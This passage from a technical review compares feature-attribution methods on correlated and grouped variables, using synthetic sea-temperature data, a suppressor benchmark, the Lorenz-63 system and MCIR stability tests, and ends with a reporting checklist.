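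The test used artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with the correlations found in real monthly data. Each map had 460 ocean cells. Every cell had its own randomly generated curve, made of straight segments, and the outcome was the sum of the 460 curves. A cell's true attribution was therefore the value of its curve at the cell's temperature.

To strengthen the correlations, they repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which gave nine levels of correlation. With a mixing weight of 0.1, for example, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and one of −0.4 becomes −0.26. Some negative correlations got weaker, but the average strength increased. For each level, they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million cases. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, varying only the random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

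Krell and colleagues explained each network with SHAP and with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each cell's value by the slope of the output at that value. They then correlated each attribution map with the true one. They also tried LIME, but left it out of the analysis because its maps had almost no relation to the true ones.

The attributions' average agreement with the truth did not fall as the inputs became more correlated. With 1,000 cases it rose at first, probably because smoother maps made the prediction task easier. But the spread widened, sharply at the sixth of the nine correlation levels, so some attributions were much worse than the average. With a million cases, agreement was close to perfect at every level.

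Krell and colleagues checked the attributions against the networks to find out whether the networks or the explanation methods caused the spread. In one check, they set 50 random cells to zero, compared the change in the output with the sum of those cells' attributions, and repeated this 30 times. In another, they changed one cell at a time. The scores stayed about the same as correlation increased, but they should have fallen if correlation had made the explanations less accurate. The team concluded that the networks had learned different formulas and that the attributions described each one fairly well.

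They then tested groups, using four of the ten networks and square blocks of up to 8 × 8 cells. Agreement with the truth increased substantially from single cells to 2 × 2 blocks, and the spread shrank. The improvement tended to be larger when the inputs were more strongly correlated. This suggests that the networks mostly differed in which of several neighboring cells they used, since a block's total is the same whichever neighbor is credited. But blocks can't correct for a network using one cell in place of a distant one, and sea temperatures in distant regions can also be correlated.

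Krell and colleagues got nearly the same results whether they applied SHAP to whole blocks or added up the SHAP values of single cells. This agreement is weak evidence that SHAP was accurate, although they count it as further support. The two totals must be equal for any model that is a sum of single-cell curves, however correlated the cells are, and for any model in which cells interact only in pairs. The networks had learned to imitate a sum, so the totals would probably have agreed even if SHAP handled dependence badly.

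The study also suggests that analysts who don't know the correct attribution could check whether several networks' attributions agree. The more the ten networks' attributions agreed with one another, the more they tended to agree with the correct one. This relation was roughly linear, but it may not hold for other data or other kinds of network.

### The suppressor benchmark

An older benchmark includes a built-in attribution, although only for single variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class affects pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affects the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels are suppressors because a classifier can use them to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

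The classifiers were linear, so their weights describe exactly how inputs determine their outputs. The benchmark scores an attribution by how often a randomly chosen class-related pixel gets more importance than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, and SHAP did moderately well. The best methods, which measure how each pixel varies with the classifier's output, came close to 1.

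The classifier's own weights also gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. This is the clearest evidence that a built-in attribution can mislead someone who wants to know which variables are related to the class. But it isn't evidence that the weights describe the classifier wrongly, because the classifier does use those pixels.

The benchmark also favors methods that measure whether each pixel is related to the class by itself, because it counts only such pixels as important. Two of the top methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced maps for single images that closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without explaining a particular decision well.

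### Known equations, several correct answers

Even when the process behind the data is fully known, there can be more than one correct attribution. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three coupled variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

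They trained a neural network to predict all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). They then calculated three reference answers from the equations, without using the network:

- **Sensitivity:** how much a small change in each variable changes the forecast
- **Weighted sensitivity:** the sensitivity multiplied by the variable's current value
- **Accumulated sensitivity:** the sensitivity averaged along a straight line from a baseline state to the current one, multiplied by how far the variable is from the baseline

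Each reference matches the definition of one family of explanation methods. SHAP matches the accumulated reference because both compare a case with a chosen baseline. Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods with the references at 500 states of the system. When a method and a reference shared a definition, the correlation between their magnitudes was 0.86 to 0.99, except for one method that ignores negative contributions inside the network. When the definitions differed, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A benchmark with a single reference can therefore give a low score to a method that correctly computes a different quantity.

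The study also compared explanations with forecast accuracy. In some regions of the system, small disturbances grow much faster in one direction than in others. The network's forecasts were worse there, but its attributions were closer to the references for six of the seven methods. Attributions were furthest from the references in stable regions, where forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues suggest this is because errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities.

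The simplest of the seven methods computes the slope of the network's output without approximation, so when that slope differs from the slope in the equations, the network itself has learned something wrong. A built-in decomposition would repeat the error even if it described the network perfectly.

Higgs and colleagues did not test groups of variables. But they point out that changing one physical variable at a time can produce states that could never occur, and suggest changing physically linked variables together when testing explanations of larger systems.

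### When variables and groups disagree

Two rankings can contain different variables from the same groups, or mostly the same variables but different groups. For example, if letters stand for groups, the lists $a_1, b_1$ and $a_2, b_2$ share both groups but no variables. The lists $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1$ and $a_1, a_2, a_3, c_1$ share three of the five variables found in either list, an overlap of 0.60, but only one of the three groups, an overlap of 0.33.

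Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, measured both kinds of overlap. Their method is a post-hoc importance score for single variables. Let $U$ be the information about the model's output that a variable adds to what a few strongly related variables already provide, and $J$ the information that the variable and those related variables provide together. The score is $2U/(U+J)$. For example, if $U$ is 0.2 bits and $J$ is 1 bit, the variable scores 0.33.

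They applied MCIR to a random forest that recognizes six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 smartphone measurements. To test stability, they compared the top 30 variables from all the cases with the top 30 from a sample, without retraining the model. They grouped variables with correlations of at least 0.85 in absolute value. With 60 percent of the cases, the overlaps were:

| Method | Same variables | Same groups |
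|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.627 | 0.655 |
| PCIR (how a variable moves with the output) | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| SHAP | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| HSIC (a general measure of dependence) | 0.787 | 0.742 |

MCIR was the only method whose overlap increased at the group level, but it had the lowest overlap by both measures. With 20 and 40 percent of the cases, however, it had the highest group overlap of the four methods. In a separate test that varied the correlation threshold, SHAP had the highest group overlap at every threshold (0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for MCIR). The ranking therefore depends heavily on the test setup.

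The two measures also differed in models of household electricity demand in five areas of Norway. Sengupta and colleagues compared the top eight of 28 variables from the full data with the top eight from samples of 200 cases. The average overlap was 0.65 for variables and 0.70 for groups. In area NO5, it was 0.60 for variables and 0.71 for groups, which suggests that different samples often picked different members of the same group. But in NO1, it was slightly lower for groups (0.62) than for variables (0.64).

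These tests measure only whether a ranking is repeatable. To test whether rankings are correct, the team used a simulated electricity model in which four variables determined the output and others were correlated proxies. MCIR gave 98 percent of the credit to the four real variables. An estimate of how Shapley values divide the explained variance gave them only 33 percent and gave the proxies 66 percent. A deletion test couldn't distinguish between these very different divisions of credit, since the two methods scored 0.66 and 0.68, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 across ten runs.

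Deletion results also varied between datasets. MCIR scored best of four methods on features from an image classifier, but worst of four in all five Norwegian areas.

Another experiment added near-copies of the most important variable to the simulated electricity data. With 40 copies, the ranking of the four real variables changed less under MCIR than under PCIR or mutual information (Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.47 for MCIR, 0 for PCIR and −0.33 for mutual information). But with five copies, the ranking under mutual information did not change, while MCIR's tau was 0.53.

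Like leave-one-out importance, MCIR has the weakness that two exact copies of a variable can both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a representative then requires outside knowledge, an asymmetric rule or a score for the group.

### The case for built-in decompositions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general argument for building attribution into a model. Ordinary training optimizes only the predictions, so a post-hoc method may recover what the model relied on, but nothing guarantees that it will.

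A built-in decomposition avoids this gap because it uses the same quantities as the decision. It also avoids sampling error. A linear classifier's terms require no extra model evaluations, while SHAP needed 10,000 per case to give stable results in the sea-temperature study. With 1,000 or 5,000, its results changed between repeated runs.

An exact account of a model can still misdescribe the system that produced the data, as the suppressor weights and the Lorenz network show. This is a serious objection only if the goal is to learn about that system rather than to explain the model's decisions.

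*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also argues that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary, because equally accurate models can rely on different variables. Built-in decompositions can be arbitrary for the same reason, as the scorecard with two copies of one variable showed. Building the attribution into the model solves this problem only if training also favors one way of dividing the credit between variables, as the penalty in fractional naive Bayes does.

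Post-hoc methods can also group variables. Owen values and group Shapley values can do this for any trained classifier, and *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) describes BlockCIR, which scores related variables as a set to avoid counting shared information twice.

For additive classifiers, each term minus its average is exactly the Shapley value with marginal replacement, and the same is true of group totals. Built-in and post-hoc attributions can therefore differ only if the post-hoc method uses another kind of replacement, a different baseline or too few samples. The choice between them matters more when groups interact, because even an exact built-in sum depends on how the designer chose to divide the interaction.

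### The missing test

Of the four combinations, grouped built-in decompositions have the weakest evidence:

| | Single variables | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Linear weights in the suppressor benchmark | No direct comparison with grouped post-hoc attributions on a known answer |
| Post-hoc | All four studies above | Blocks of cells in the sea-temperature study |

Bosschieter and colleagues checked group scores for additive models on simulated data, but those scores measure importance across a dataset, and the study didn't compare them with a post-hoc method. The test of ShapBPT used an artificial image model with a known answer, but compared only post-hoc methods.

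A fair test would use one classifier with interactions between groups, such as Sum-of-Parts or a version of PSP-HDC that multiplies groups. The researcher would define the groups in advance, then compare the classifier's own group contributions with group Shapley values that use the same baseline. Repeating the test on retrained classifiers would show how much of the error comes from the explanation and how much from what each classifier learned.

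### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a checklist for stating them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For coupled variables, a report should state at least the following:

1. **The evidence and its scale.** Name the class, the rival class and the cases used for comparison, and say whether the numbers are log-odds, score margins or probabilities.
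2. **The replacement rule.** Say whether missing variables took marginal values, conditional values or a fixed baseline. For a built-in decomposition, give the point from which it measures each variable. In the earlier Gaussian example, this choice alone changed a suppressor's share from −2.22 to +0.67.
3. **The groups.** Explain how and when the analyst chose them, and list any strong dependence or interaction that remains between groups. If another reasonable grouping changes the ranking, give both results.
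4. **The spread across retrained models.** Give the number of models, what varied between them and how often each important pair changed order. If the report explains a deployed model, show that model's own attribution separately from the average.
5. **Unresolved ties.** Give the group's total and say which members have no settled order. For the two tumor measurements in the retraining experiment, this means reporting perimeter and area as tied.
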